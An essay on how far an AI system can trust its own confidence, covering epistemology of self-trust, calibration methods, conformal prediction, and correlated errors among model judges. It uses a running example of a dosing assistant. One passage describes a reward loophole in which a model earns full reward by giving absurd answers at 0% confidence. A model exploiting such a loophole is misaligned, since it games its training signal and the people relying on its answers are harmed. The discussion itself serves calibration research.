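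By 2021, Christensen was arguing that Connie's mismatch could be rational. In his later version of the story, most experts persuade her that rationality requires people to think for themselves. She must then regard her compromises on other questions as irrational. But she made them because the experts were more likely than she was to be right, and thinking for oneself isn't the same as being accurate. She can therefore keep the compromises, and they can still make sense to her.

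This is a better answer than a special exemption, at least for the assistant. If the pharmacist persuades it that changing one's mind when someone disagrees is unprincipled, her figure is still just as good evidence about the dose. The answer is less helpful if she argues that yielding makes answers less accurate, because if the assistant doubts the rule for that reason, it must also doubt that its compromise is likely to be right. The two ideals then still conflict, although a record of how often yielding had improved its answers could settle the dispute.

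### What "I am unreliable" can mean

When a model gives a dose and adds "I am unreliable," the warning could mean several things, some of which conflict with its answer.

| Meaning | Is it coherent? | Information about this answer |
|---|---|---|
| This dose has a 30% chance of being wrong | Yes, if the model is 70% confident in it | Some, if the model gives higher risks to wrong doses than to right ones |
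| I get 30% of such doses wrong | Yes, if the model has allowed for this or has reason to think this dose is an exception | Only the average risk |
| My answer to this yes-or-no question is probably wrong | No, because the model should favour the other answer | A lot if it is true, because the user can reverse the answer |
| This dose is probably wrong, but every other dose is less likely | Yes | Some, on the same condition as in the first row |
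| All my judgements are often wrong, including this one | Yes | None, unless the model says it more often when it is wrong |
| All my judgements are false, including this one | No, because if it were true it would be false | None, on the same condition as in the row above |

Egan and Elga's distinction explains why a yes-or-no question differs from a question about a dose. A source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is useless, but one that is wrong 90% of the time is useful to anyone who knows its record, because they can take the opposite answer. The source itself can't coherently keep favouring an answer to which it assigns a 90% chance of being wrong. With many possible doses, there is no single opposite answer. A dose with a 30% chance of being right may still be the best candidate, so the model can coherently recommend it while assigning a 70% chance that it is wrong.

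If a model reports that it is broadly unreliable, that is also a reason to doubt the judgement behind the report. But the model can't restore its original confidence by dismissing the report, because its reason for doing so would be that its judgement is poor. Suppose a dose is 90% likely to be right if the model's judgement is sound and 50% likely if it is poor. If the model thinks there is a 60% chance that its judgement is poor, it should be 66% confident in the dose. If it then trusts that conclusion less and lowers the 60% to 40%, its confidence rises to 74%. It would return to 90% only if it rejected the conclusion altogether. Hume noticed something similar about scepticism, which uses reason to argue against reason. As the argument weakens trust in reason, it also weakens trust in itself, but this doesn't fully restore trust in reason.

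A user can learn from a model's warning that it may be unreliable without trusting the model to judge its own reliability. A pilot who radios that her thinking feels muddled gives the controller good evidence of hypoxia, even if she is too muddled to judge her own condition, because clear-headed pilots rarely send such messages. Similarly, a model's warning is informative if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to carry it, whether or not the model has insight into its faults. A warning attached to every answer doesn't help the user choose which to recheck, even if it is sincere and accurate.

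An AI system's confidence can even fall more when it succeeds than when it fails. In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell further on the tasks where it succeeded than on those where it failed. Anyone who took a steep fall as a sign of failure would have been misled, because the record made it a weak sign of success.

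## How much trust in its own judgement a reasoner needs

Someone who doubts her own judgement still has to rely on some of it. A pilot who suspects hypoxia trusts her eyes to read the altimeter and her memory of what thin air does to people. If she doubted those as well, she would have no reason left to suspect hypoxia. A reasoner can't check all of her judgement before trusting any of it, because checking takes judgement too, so she has to start with some trust in herself. It is harder to say how much trust she needs and what should make her give it up.

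### Using one faculty to check another

The philosopher William Alston argued in the 1980s that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on it. A person can test her eyesight with a tape measure, but she has to see or feel the tape. The same is true of memory and reasoning, since a test of memory requires remembering earlier results and a test of reasoning requires reasoning about its results. Alston called such arguments epistemically circular. An ordinary circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, whereas here the person giving the argument depends on the conclusion, that perception is reliable, every time she accepts a premise.

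Alston thought an argument for the reliability of perception that relies on perception may still have justified premises that support its conclusion, if perception is in fact reliable. However, a fortune-teller could defend her crystal ball by citing what she sees in it, so this kind of argument can't help anyone choose between perception and crystal balls. Roxanne's defence of her fuel gauge had the same weakness, but she could have checked the fuel level with a dipstick, while a person who questions all her faculties at once has no other way to check them.

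Richard Foley concluded that all inquiry involves some trust in one's own faculties that no prior argument has justified. But this trust is only a starting presumption, and evidence can remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range and confidently identifies number three in the line-up as the killer. She then learns of research showing that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. This gives her reason to distrust her identification, though she must still trust her ability to read and understand the research. A challenge to her judgement also has to be credible. If a known practical joker says with a smirk that he has put a hallucinogen in her coffee, she may reasonably ignore him.

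### Default trust and earned trust

A person trusts a source by default if she relies on it simply because she has no reason to doubt it. A source earns trust through a track record that someone has compiled without relying on that source. Whoever compiles the record has to trust her own eyes and arithmetic by default, so earned trust depends on some default trust, though not necessarily in the source being tested.

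The usual reasons for trusting human faculties by default apply only partly to a trained system. One reason is that people have no alternative. A language model without tools is in a similar position while it works on an answer, because it can check its work only with more of its own computation. That may justify the model in using its abilities, but it doesn't justify any particular percentage as an estimate of its reliability. It also doesn't give the pharmacist a reason to trust the model's dose, since she can look the dose up or calculate it herself.

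Another reason for people to trust their own judgement is that the world corrects their mistakes. Someone who badly misjudges the distance to a kerb soon finds out, and natural selection has presumably removed some of the worst errors, though it favours survival rather than truth as such. Training also corrects a model, but only towards whatever the reward measures. A model trained on arithmetic problems with known answers has this kind of reason to trust its arithmetic. It has much less reason to trust its answer about a rarely mentioned dosing rule, especially if its later training rewarded answers that people liked.

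Human faculties also support one another, as when an object feels the way it looks. A model's abilities come largely from the same body of text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that they are reliable. If that text often repeats a wrong dosing rule, the model may use the rule both to calculate a dose and to check the result.

Foley argued that people who trust themselves should also give some initial trust to others, because other people have similar faculties and have learned in similar surroundings. A pharmacist's trust in herself gives her only a weak reason to trust a language model, because the model learned from human writing but doesn't produce answers the way she does.

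It is fairly clear that the dosing assistant is no longer entitled to trust its calculations by default, even if it was at first. When it stated 95% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time, and a specific reason for doubt like this removes the presumption of trust.

### Deferring to a later self

Philosophers have also tried to state exactly what trusting a source commits someone to. The best-known attempt is Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which concerns a person's trust in her own future opinions:

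P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

P₀ is her confidence now and P₁ is her confidence later. Supposing she will later be 90% confident of a claim, she should be 90% confident of it now. If the assistant is going to recheck a dose and expects to end up either 90% or 40% confident in it, with equal probability, Reflection requires it to be 65% confident now, which is the average. If it were 80% confident, it would expect its confidence to fall on average but would not yet have adjusted for that.

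Reflection is a sensible rule only if the later self will be in at least as good a position to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would entrance him and so had no reason to adopt in advance whatever he would believe while listening.

A version for the present moment replaces P₁ with P₀, so that a person's confidence on the supposition that she is 95% confident should itself be 95%. This seems almost too obvious to question, but a doctor who learns that she hasn't slept for 36 hours has good reason to think her confidence in a diagnosis is too high. The encyclopedia calls her attitude Refraction:

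P₀(q | P₀(q) = x) < x

As with the assistant's 95% confidence in its dose, she can't coherently keep a level of confidence she thinks is too high if she knows exactly how confident she is. She has to lower it until she no longer thinks it's too high.

### Deferring to the ideal opinion

A reasoner might instead defer to the opinion that her evidence really supports. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, motivates this idea with two people who are each 70% confident that a Democrat will be the next US president. Ava doubts that 70% is exactly right, but she has no idea whether it is too high or too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden is a Republican who has learned that he nearly always overestimates unpleasant possibilities, and he should lower his figure. Both judgements fit the principle called Rational Reflection:

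P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q)

Here P′ is a complete set of degrees of confidence that might be ideal for her evidence. If she thinks the ideal confidence in a claim is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, she should be 70% confident.

The unmarked clock is a counterexample to Rational Reflection. In the simplified version described earlier, the minute hand is at 20, and a look at the clock justifies 50% confidence in the hand's true position and 25% in each neighbouring one. Chloe knows that 50% confidence in 20 is ideal only if the hand is at 20. So if she supposes that 50% is ideal, she should be certain that the hand is at 20, but Rational Reflection requires her to be only 50% confident.

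The conflict also arises in cases that don't involve clocks. Let q be the claim that P′ is ideal. Given that P′ is ideal, q is certain, so the left side of the equation is 1. The right side must then be 1 too, which means that P′ includes complete certainty that P′ is ideal. Rational Reflection therefore lets a reasoner defer only to opinions that include that certainty about themselves. A pilot with a credible warning of hypoxia shouldn't be certain that her opinions are ideal, even if she turns out to be unaffected.

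Christensen considered several ways out. One was that Chloe's degrees of confidence might be rational only as long as she doesn't know which ones each position of the hand would justify. Adam Elga's solution was to change the principle. His New Rational Reflection is

P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q | P′ is ideal)

The supposition that P′ is ideal is information that P′ itself may not include, so Elga adds it to the right side as well. With the hand at 20, the ideal opinion is 50% confident in 20, but it would become certain on learning that it was the ideal one. With the hand at 19 or 21, the ideal opinion would rule out 20 on learning the same thing. Chloe's confidence in 20 should therefore be

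0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

which is what she has. The old principle would have given her 37.5%.

Elga's principle also explains why Chloe can keep a figure that may be too high but can't be too low, while Brayden has to lower his. If Chloe learned the ideal figure, she would also learn where the hand is. If Brayden learned that his ideal figure was 50%, he would learn nothing more about the election, so he should move to 50%.

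McCutcheon (2018) objects in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* that an ideal agent makes only random errors, not systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga overlook this. If he is right, the clock puzzle doesn't refute the original principle for ideal agents. That would be little help to a language model, whose errors are often systematic.

### Trust as willingness to delegate

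New Rational Reflection, by contrast, is too permissive. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that a person can satisfy it while deferring to a source she knows is wrong. The paper's example has the same structure as Dorst's case of the sycophants Sybil and Phan. Suppose one of the two is the expert, and each is 80% confident that the other is. An onlooker thinks the chances are even. Conditional on Sybil being the expert, the onlooker is certain that Sybil is, and Sybil would be certain too if she learned it, so the onlooker satisfies the principle. But if the onlooker lets the expert bet a dollar for her on which of the two is the expert, she is sure to lose, because Sybil would bet on Phan and Phan would bet on Sybil. If she picked one herself, she would break even on average.

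Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference in terms of decisions. To defer to a source is to prefer, for any choice one might face, to let the source's opinions settle it instead of one's own. They call this condition Value:

E(S) ≥ E(O) for every available option O

E is the expected payoff according to the person's own opinions, and S is the strategy of doing whatever the source's opinions recommend. Suppose that if Sybil is the expert, she is 90% confident that she is, and if Phan is the expert, he is 80% confident that he is. The onlooker should want the expert to place the bet, because the expert would always win. This source would fail the original Reflection-style test because the expert isn't certain of being the expert, but it is clearly worth deferring to.

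The simplest rule linking the two sets of opinions is Simple Trust:

P(q | the source's confidence in q ≥ t) ≥ t

On learning that the source is at least 80% confident, one should be at least 80% confident too. Likewise, on learning that it is at most 20% confident, one should be at most 20% confident. This rule excludes deferring to the sycophants. Dorst had earlier pointed out that if the source is one's own ideal opinion, the rule limits how far one's confidence can differ from what one thinks it should be. If a reasoner should be at least 90% confident that she should be at least 80% confident in a claim, then she should be at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, confident in it. If she should be 90% confident that her confidence should be at most 20%, then it should be at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%. This allows the mild akrasia that Dorst defends, but it doesn't allow a reasoner to be 95% confident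 in a dose while nearly certain that the calculation justifies almost no confidence in it.

Simple Trust still doesn't guarantee that delegating every decision is wise. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a person satisfies Simple Trust, and even a stronger version that covers conditional probabilities, but expects to lose by delegating. She gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so she expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The source would always take the bet, because it expects a gain of at least 0.3 whichever of its possible opinions it has.

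The remedy is to apply the rule to estimates of any quantity X, such as the payoff of a bet, as well as to the probabilities of claims. Dorst and colleagues call the result Total Trust:

E(X | the source's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

Total Trust and Value are provably equivalent. Both are also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, provided that accuracy covers estimates of quantities as well as probabilities.

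In practice, people defer to a source on some questions and not others. The blog post *Local Trust* applies the idea to a weather forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident. When she forecasts a 75% chance of rain, the listener's best estimate is 70%. The listener would still rather use Alice's forecasts than the estimates she had before hearing them. For example, suppose Alice forecasts 25%, 75% and 95% equally often, and it rains after 25%, 70% and 95% of those forecasts. Each day the listener is offered a bet that costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Without a forecast she thinks rain is 63% likely, so she would decline and gain nothing. Alice would take the bet whenever she forecast 75% or 95%, for an average gain of 7 cents a day. If the listener heard the forecast and corrected it, she would bet only after a 95% forecast and gain an average of 7.7 cents a day.

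The dosing assistant doesn't meet even this standard. Suppose it never states more than 95% confidence, and is right 70% of the time when it states 95%. Then if the pharmacist learns that it is at least 95% confident, she should be only 70% confident, so Simple Trust fails. If the assistant could bet according to its stated confidence, it would pay 80 cents for a bet that returned a dollar if the dose was right, and lose 10 cents on average. The pharmacist may still learn something from the assistant's figure, but she should correct it before using it.

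Under these principles, self-trust requires much less than certainty that one's own judgement is sound. A reasoner can think her opinions are probably imperfect and still do best by relying on them, as long as nothing better is available. Whether this is true of her depends on how accurate she is, which none of the formulas specify.

### Why a formal system can't endorse all its own proofs

Mathematical logic gives a sharper limit on self-endorsement. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules in which a mechanical procedure can check whether something is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can also express claims about its own proofs by coding them as numbers. It would seem natural for such a system to prove, for every statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for a consistent system. Writing T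 for the system, ⊢ for "proves" and Prov(P) for "P is provable in T", his theorem states:

if T ⊢ Prov(P) → P, then T ⊢ P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove that its proofs of P would be trustworthy only if it can already prove P. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence L that the system proves is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Any proof of L can be turned into a proof of P, because the system can also prove that L is provable and then apply L. The system can prove this general fact, so it proves that if L is provable, P is provable. Suppose it also proves that if P is provable, then P is true. It then proves that if L is provable, P is true, which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L, so it can prove that L is provable, and P follows.

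The theorem assumes that the system contains enough arithmetic to represent and verify its own proofs. Dan Willard has described weaker systems that can prove their own consistency, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. A stronger system can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, so the same question arises about the stronger system, much as it did with Alston's faculties.

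Löb's theorem allows a language model to estimate its own reliability, and it doesn't show that the model is unreliable. A model that estimates that 70% of its doses are right is making a statistical claim about its record, which anyone can test. Even if a system could prove its own soundness, the proof would be little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that all its proofs are sound. Among systems of this strength, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency.

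### Learning to trust one's own probabilities

A reasoner that uses probabilities can trust itself without proving that it is sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day, while a separate process slowly produces theorems. The algorithm has to give good probabilities before the proofs arrive. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to work out the digit.

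"Logical Induction" defines good probabilities using a market. Each statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program could carry out can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor's errors therefore can't have a lasting pattern that such a program could exploit.

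Logical inductors come to trust their own future probabilities. In rough form:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where φ is a mathematical statement and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give the twin prime conjecture more than 95%, it should give the conjecture at least about 95% now. This has the form of Simple Trust, with the later self as the source, and unlike Reflection it doesn't require an exact match.

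The precise theorem blurs the threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the present self as able to see the later self's beliefs only with limited precision. If p is 95% and the blur is one point wide, a later probability of 95.5% counts as half above the threshold. Without such a blur, a statement about the reasoner's own probabilities could create a paradox, like the earlier question of whether the percentage a model is about to write will be below 50. If each statement in a series is true exactly when a logical inductor gives it a probability below 50%, the inductor's probabilities for the statements approach 50% without settling on either side.

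A logical inductor also comes to trust Peano arithmetic, within limits. For any proof length that a program can compute, however enormous, it becomes almost certain that no proof up to that length leads to a contradiction. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length never approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the first result alone would be unimpressive, since a reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would also achieve it. A logical inductor differs from such a reasoner because it learns to distrust inconsistent theories, often long before a contradiction turns up. So, unlike Roxanne with her gauge, it could have ended up distrusting arithmetic.

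All these guarantees concern the long run, and the bounds on how long that might be are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The guarantees also assume that the theorem-producing process is sound enough never to rule out every consistent possibility. The inductor is therefore steadily corrected from outside. It earns its self-trust in the sense used above, though it may extend that trust to statements nobody has checked yet.

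Language models have no such guarantee, because nobody builds them to satisfy the market condition, and their errors can follow simple patterns for a long time. A trader who sold shares in the dosing assistant's answers at 95 cents each would pay out 70 cents a share on average, making 25 cents on each for as long as the assistant failed to learn from its record.

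## Checking a self-estimate against outside evidence

The trader who sells shares in the assistant's answers at 95 cents makes money only because someone eventually finds out which doses were right, and that information is outside evidence. A pharmacist can provide it by working out the correct doses from a reference book. These correct answers, called labels, don't depend on the assistant, so comparing its answers with them reveals even the errors that its own review would repeat.

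### Rescaling confidence with known answers

Temperature scaling needs the least data. A language model computes a raw score for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the raw score of answer i. A T above 1 evens the probabilities out, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. To choose T, someone takes questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, often a few hundred, and finds the value that minimises the average of −log p for the right answers. Kadavath's team used an adjustment of this kind on their chat-trained model.

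The same method works for stated confidence if the hospital first converts each percentage q into log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). For an assistant that is right 70% of the time when it states 95%, the best T is about 3.5. This T would also turn 99% into 79% and 80% into 60%, but the record in the example contains only answers at 95%, so those two corrections depend on a single T suiting the whole scale.

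That assumption can fail badly. One of the three models in the first section was always right when it stated 95% confidence and always wrong when it stated 85%. No value of T can fix this, because dividing the log odds by a positive number leaves every confidence on the same side of 50%. The rescaling also keeps stated confidences in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. It isn't guaranteed to work on new questions either, and depends on how well the labelled questions represent them.

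### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose the hospital has 99 past questions with four candidate doses each, and wants 90% of its sets to contain the right dose. For each past question, it scores the right dose as 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so a high score means the model did badly. It takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, say 0.85. For a new patient, it lists every dose that scores 0.85 or less, which is every dose the model gives a probability of at least 15%. The set contains one dose if the model gives the four doses 80%, 12%, 5% and 3%, and three doses if it gives them 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%.

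With n past questions and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The method meets its target because the right dose for the new patient also has a score, and that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could equally well have arrived in any order, as they could if all were random draws from the same stream of patients. The model's quality doesn't matter to the proof, so a poor model still meets the target, but with longer lists.

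The guarantee holds on average across patients. If four-fifths of the doses are tablets and the rest are infusions, sets that contain the right dose for 95% of tablets and only 70% of infusions meet the 90% target exactly. The guarantee also does not imply that a set with a single dose is right 90% of the time. With fewer than 19 labelled cases, the procedure can guarantee 95% only by including every possible dose in the set.

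### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also use known answers to train the model. The reward should then make accurate confidence the best policy, and a proper scoring rule does this. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, as in the Brier score, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

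Only the last term depends on q, and it costs nothing when q = p. Overstating or understating the probability lowers the expected reward.

However, this reward has a loophole. The term p(1 − p) also vanishes when the answer is certain to be wrong, so a model could earn the full reward by giving an absurd dose with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error. The expected reward becomes p² − (q − p)², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The logarithmic score is also proper but fails here because its penalties have no limit. Even with one point for a right answer, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer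 given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar | AUROC, similar | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
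|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is what we would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer. Adding the confidence term almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. It also improved AUROC, unlike the similar reward that Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B.

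Training on outcomes produced most of the improvement on similar questions, whichever model learned from them. The separate predictor did nearly as well as the self-estimate on those questions. When the team repeated the experiment on mathematics, the predictor was better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The self-estimate's clearest advantage was on the other question sets, but its calibration error there was seven times as high as on similar questions, and the model sometimes gave confidences totaling more than 100% to incompatible answers to the same question.

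### Agents that learn from results

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on household tasks in a text-based game. With every action, the agent stated how likely it was to complete the task. It made six attempts at each training task, and the result of each attempt determined the reward for every confidence estimate the agent gave during it.

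Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from lowering the agent's average confidence, which had been 48% although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. After training, the average was between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its estimates would not have distinguished steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

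The agent did learn something about particular tasks. Over the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while a control agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Hathidara had also set a harder test in advance, in which the agent had to tell a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. No version passed, though each comparison with the untrained agent used only 7 to 13 tasks, too few to rule out a modest gain. In a second game, one version improved on this test in the early steps. Judging by the main results, such training would help a pharmacist see which kinds of dose the assistant is more likely to get wrong, but not which of its calculations were wrong.

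In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. They labelled each question by marking five attempts at it, then rewarded decisions that matched the labels. Their main measure, macro F1, averages performance on the two decisions, so a model that attempts everything scores poorly. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science.

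Training can change the ability that the model is learning to estimate. When Yang and colleagues taught six models to imitate the labels directly, without rewards, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the labels no longer matched what the models could do. Reward-based training preserved nearly all of the original performance. The team graded new attempts by each trained model before judging its decisions.

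A model might succeed at this task just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test that, the researchers compared its decisions on 722 programming problems with the success rates of an unrelated model. After controlling for the unrelated model's success, they still found a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 between the first model's decisions and its own success. The mathematics labels were lenient, however, because one right answer in five attempts was enough to pass. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt would pass about two times in three. That standard would be dangerous for drug doses.

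The confidence targets in the Gemma experiment required an answer key because they counted how many of the model's sampled answers were correct. Cacioli nevertheless describes the targets as coming from the model's own sampled answers, not from an outside source. If the targets had been based only on agreement among the answers, giving the same wrong answer ten times would have trained the model to report 95% confidence on that question.

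The original, preregistered version of that experiment kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were close to 95%, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Restoring the questions the model got wrong raised AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets from this second version among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so practice at writing varied percentages taught the model nothing about its accuracy. On exam questions of a kind absent from training, the unshuffled second version reached only 0.616.

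### A second model as checker

A hospital with few labelled doses might have a second model check the assistant. That check provides outside evidence only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. The overlap can be larger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

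Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's and 1 means that they always err on the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

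n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.4 by this measure, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

It is less clear whether a model from another company is a better choice. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. The lowest correlation Hossain and colleagues found, 0.07, was between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and adding them to the panel didn't produce a better vote than the three leading models alone.

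Unanimous agreement among models can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

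Some reported correlations overstate how much models share faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models' forecasts. But two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens, so errors can be highly correlated without any shared fault.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 checked work against lists of requirements, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. This low overlap doesn't establish that their errors are independent, because two independent checkers that each erred on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

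Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and mixed-model review using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer and not because it was a different model. The study is also small, and Song had no raw output for the same-model reviews.

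A second model would probably be useful for checking the dosing assistant, but less so than it appears. Suppose each model gets 70% of doses right, their errors have a correlation of 0.56, and they give the same wrong dose 60% of the time when both are wrong. A dose on which they agree then has an 83% chance of being right, but a pharmacist who assumed their errors were independent would put it at 90%.

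These correlations come from other tasks, so the hospital would have to measure its own by testing both models on doses with known answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small trusted set to reveal shared mistakes. A second model can reduce the number of labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof that it can't cut that number by more than half, however its verdicts are corrected, if it is no more capable than the model it assesses.

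### Deciding whether the record applies

All these methods use past cases to support a claim about a new one, and they weaken when the new case is of a different kind. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the cases are no longer exchangeable. In Damani's work, calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on other question sets, and Yax and colleagues found that on unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence went back to tracking consistency. A track record is also specific to one model. Yang and colleagues used the decisions of a policy trained for Qwen3-8B to choose which questions the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B should attempt. That policy overestimated the smaller model's ability by 11 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the policy trained for the smaller model.

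Someone therefore has to judge whether the present case resembles those in the record. If the assistant makes that judgment, the estimate again depends on the assistant's own reliability, because the ignorance that produces a wrong dose can also make the case look familiar. Suppose newborns need a different dosing rule for some drug. An assistant that knows the rule will recognize a newborn as a special case and will probably calculate the dose correctly. One that doesn't know the rule will treat the newborn as an ordinary patient, get the dose wrong, and report the level of confidence justified by its record on ordinary patients.

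This can make the assistant much less accurate on the unusual cases it fails to recognise than on unusual cases overall. Suppose it gets 90% of ordinary doses right but only 40 of 100 unusual ones, and it recognises 50 of the unusual ones as unusual. If those 50 were a random selection, about 20 of the other 50 would be right. But if they include all 40 that it calculates correctly, the other 50 are all wrong, and the assistant gives each of them 90% confidence.

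If the hospital decides in advance which record applies to which doses, its rules will cover only differences that somebody has thought of. The hospital can also recheck a random sample of current doses, regardless of the assistant's confidence in them. A sample of 200 would measure the assistant's current accuracy to within about six percentage points across all doses, including kinds of case nobody anticipated. But if newborns' infusions make up 1% of all doses, the sample would contain about two of them, too few to measure accuracy for newborns. A pharmacist still has to decide which past cases are relevant to such a patient. She may choose wrongly, but she may also have learned a rule that was missing from the assistant's training.

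## Acting on a self-estimate that may be wrong

However the assistant estimates its own reliability, it then has to give the dose, withhold it or ask for a check. An error in the estimate does harm only when it changes that choice, and whether it does depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right dose scores 1, a wrong one loses λ points, and giving no dose scores 0. If the dose has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of

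p − (1 − p)λ

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

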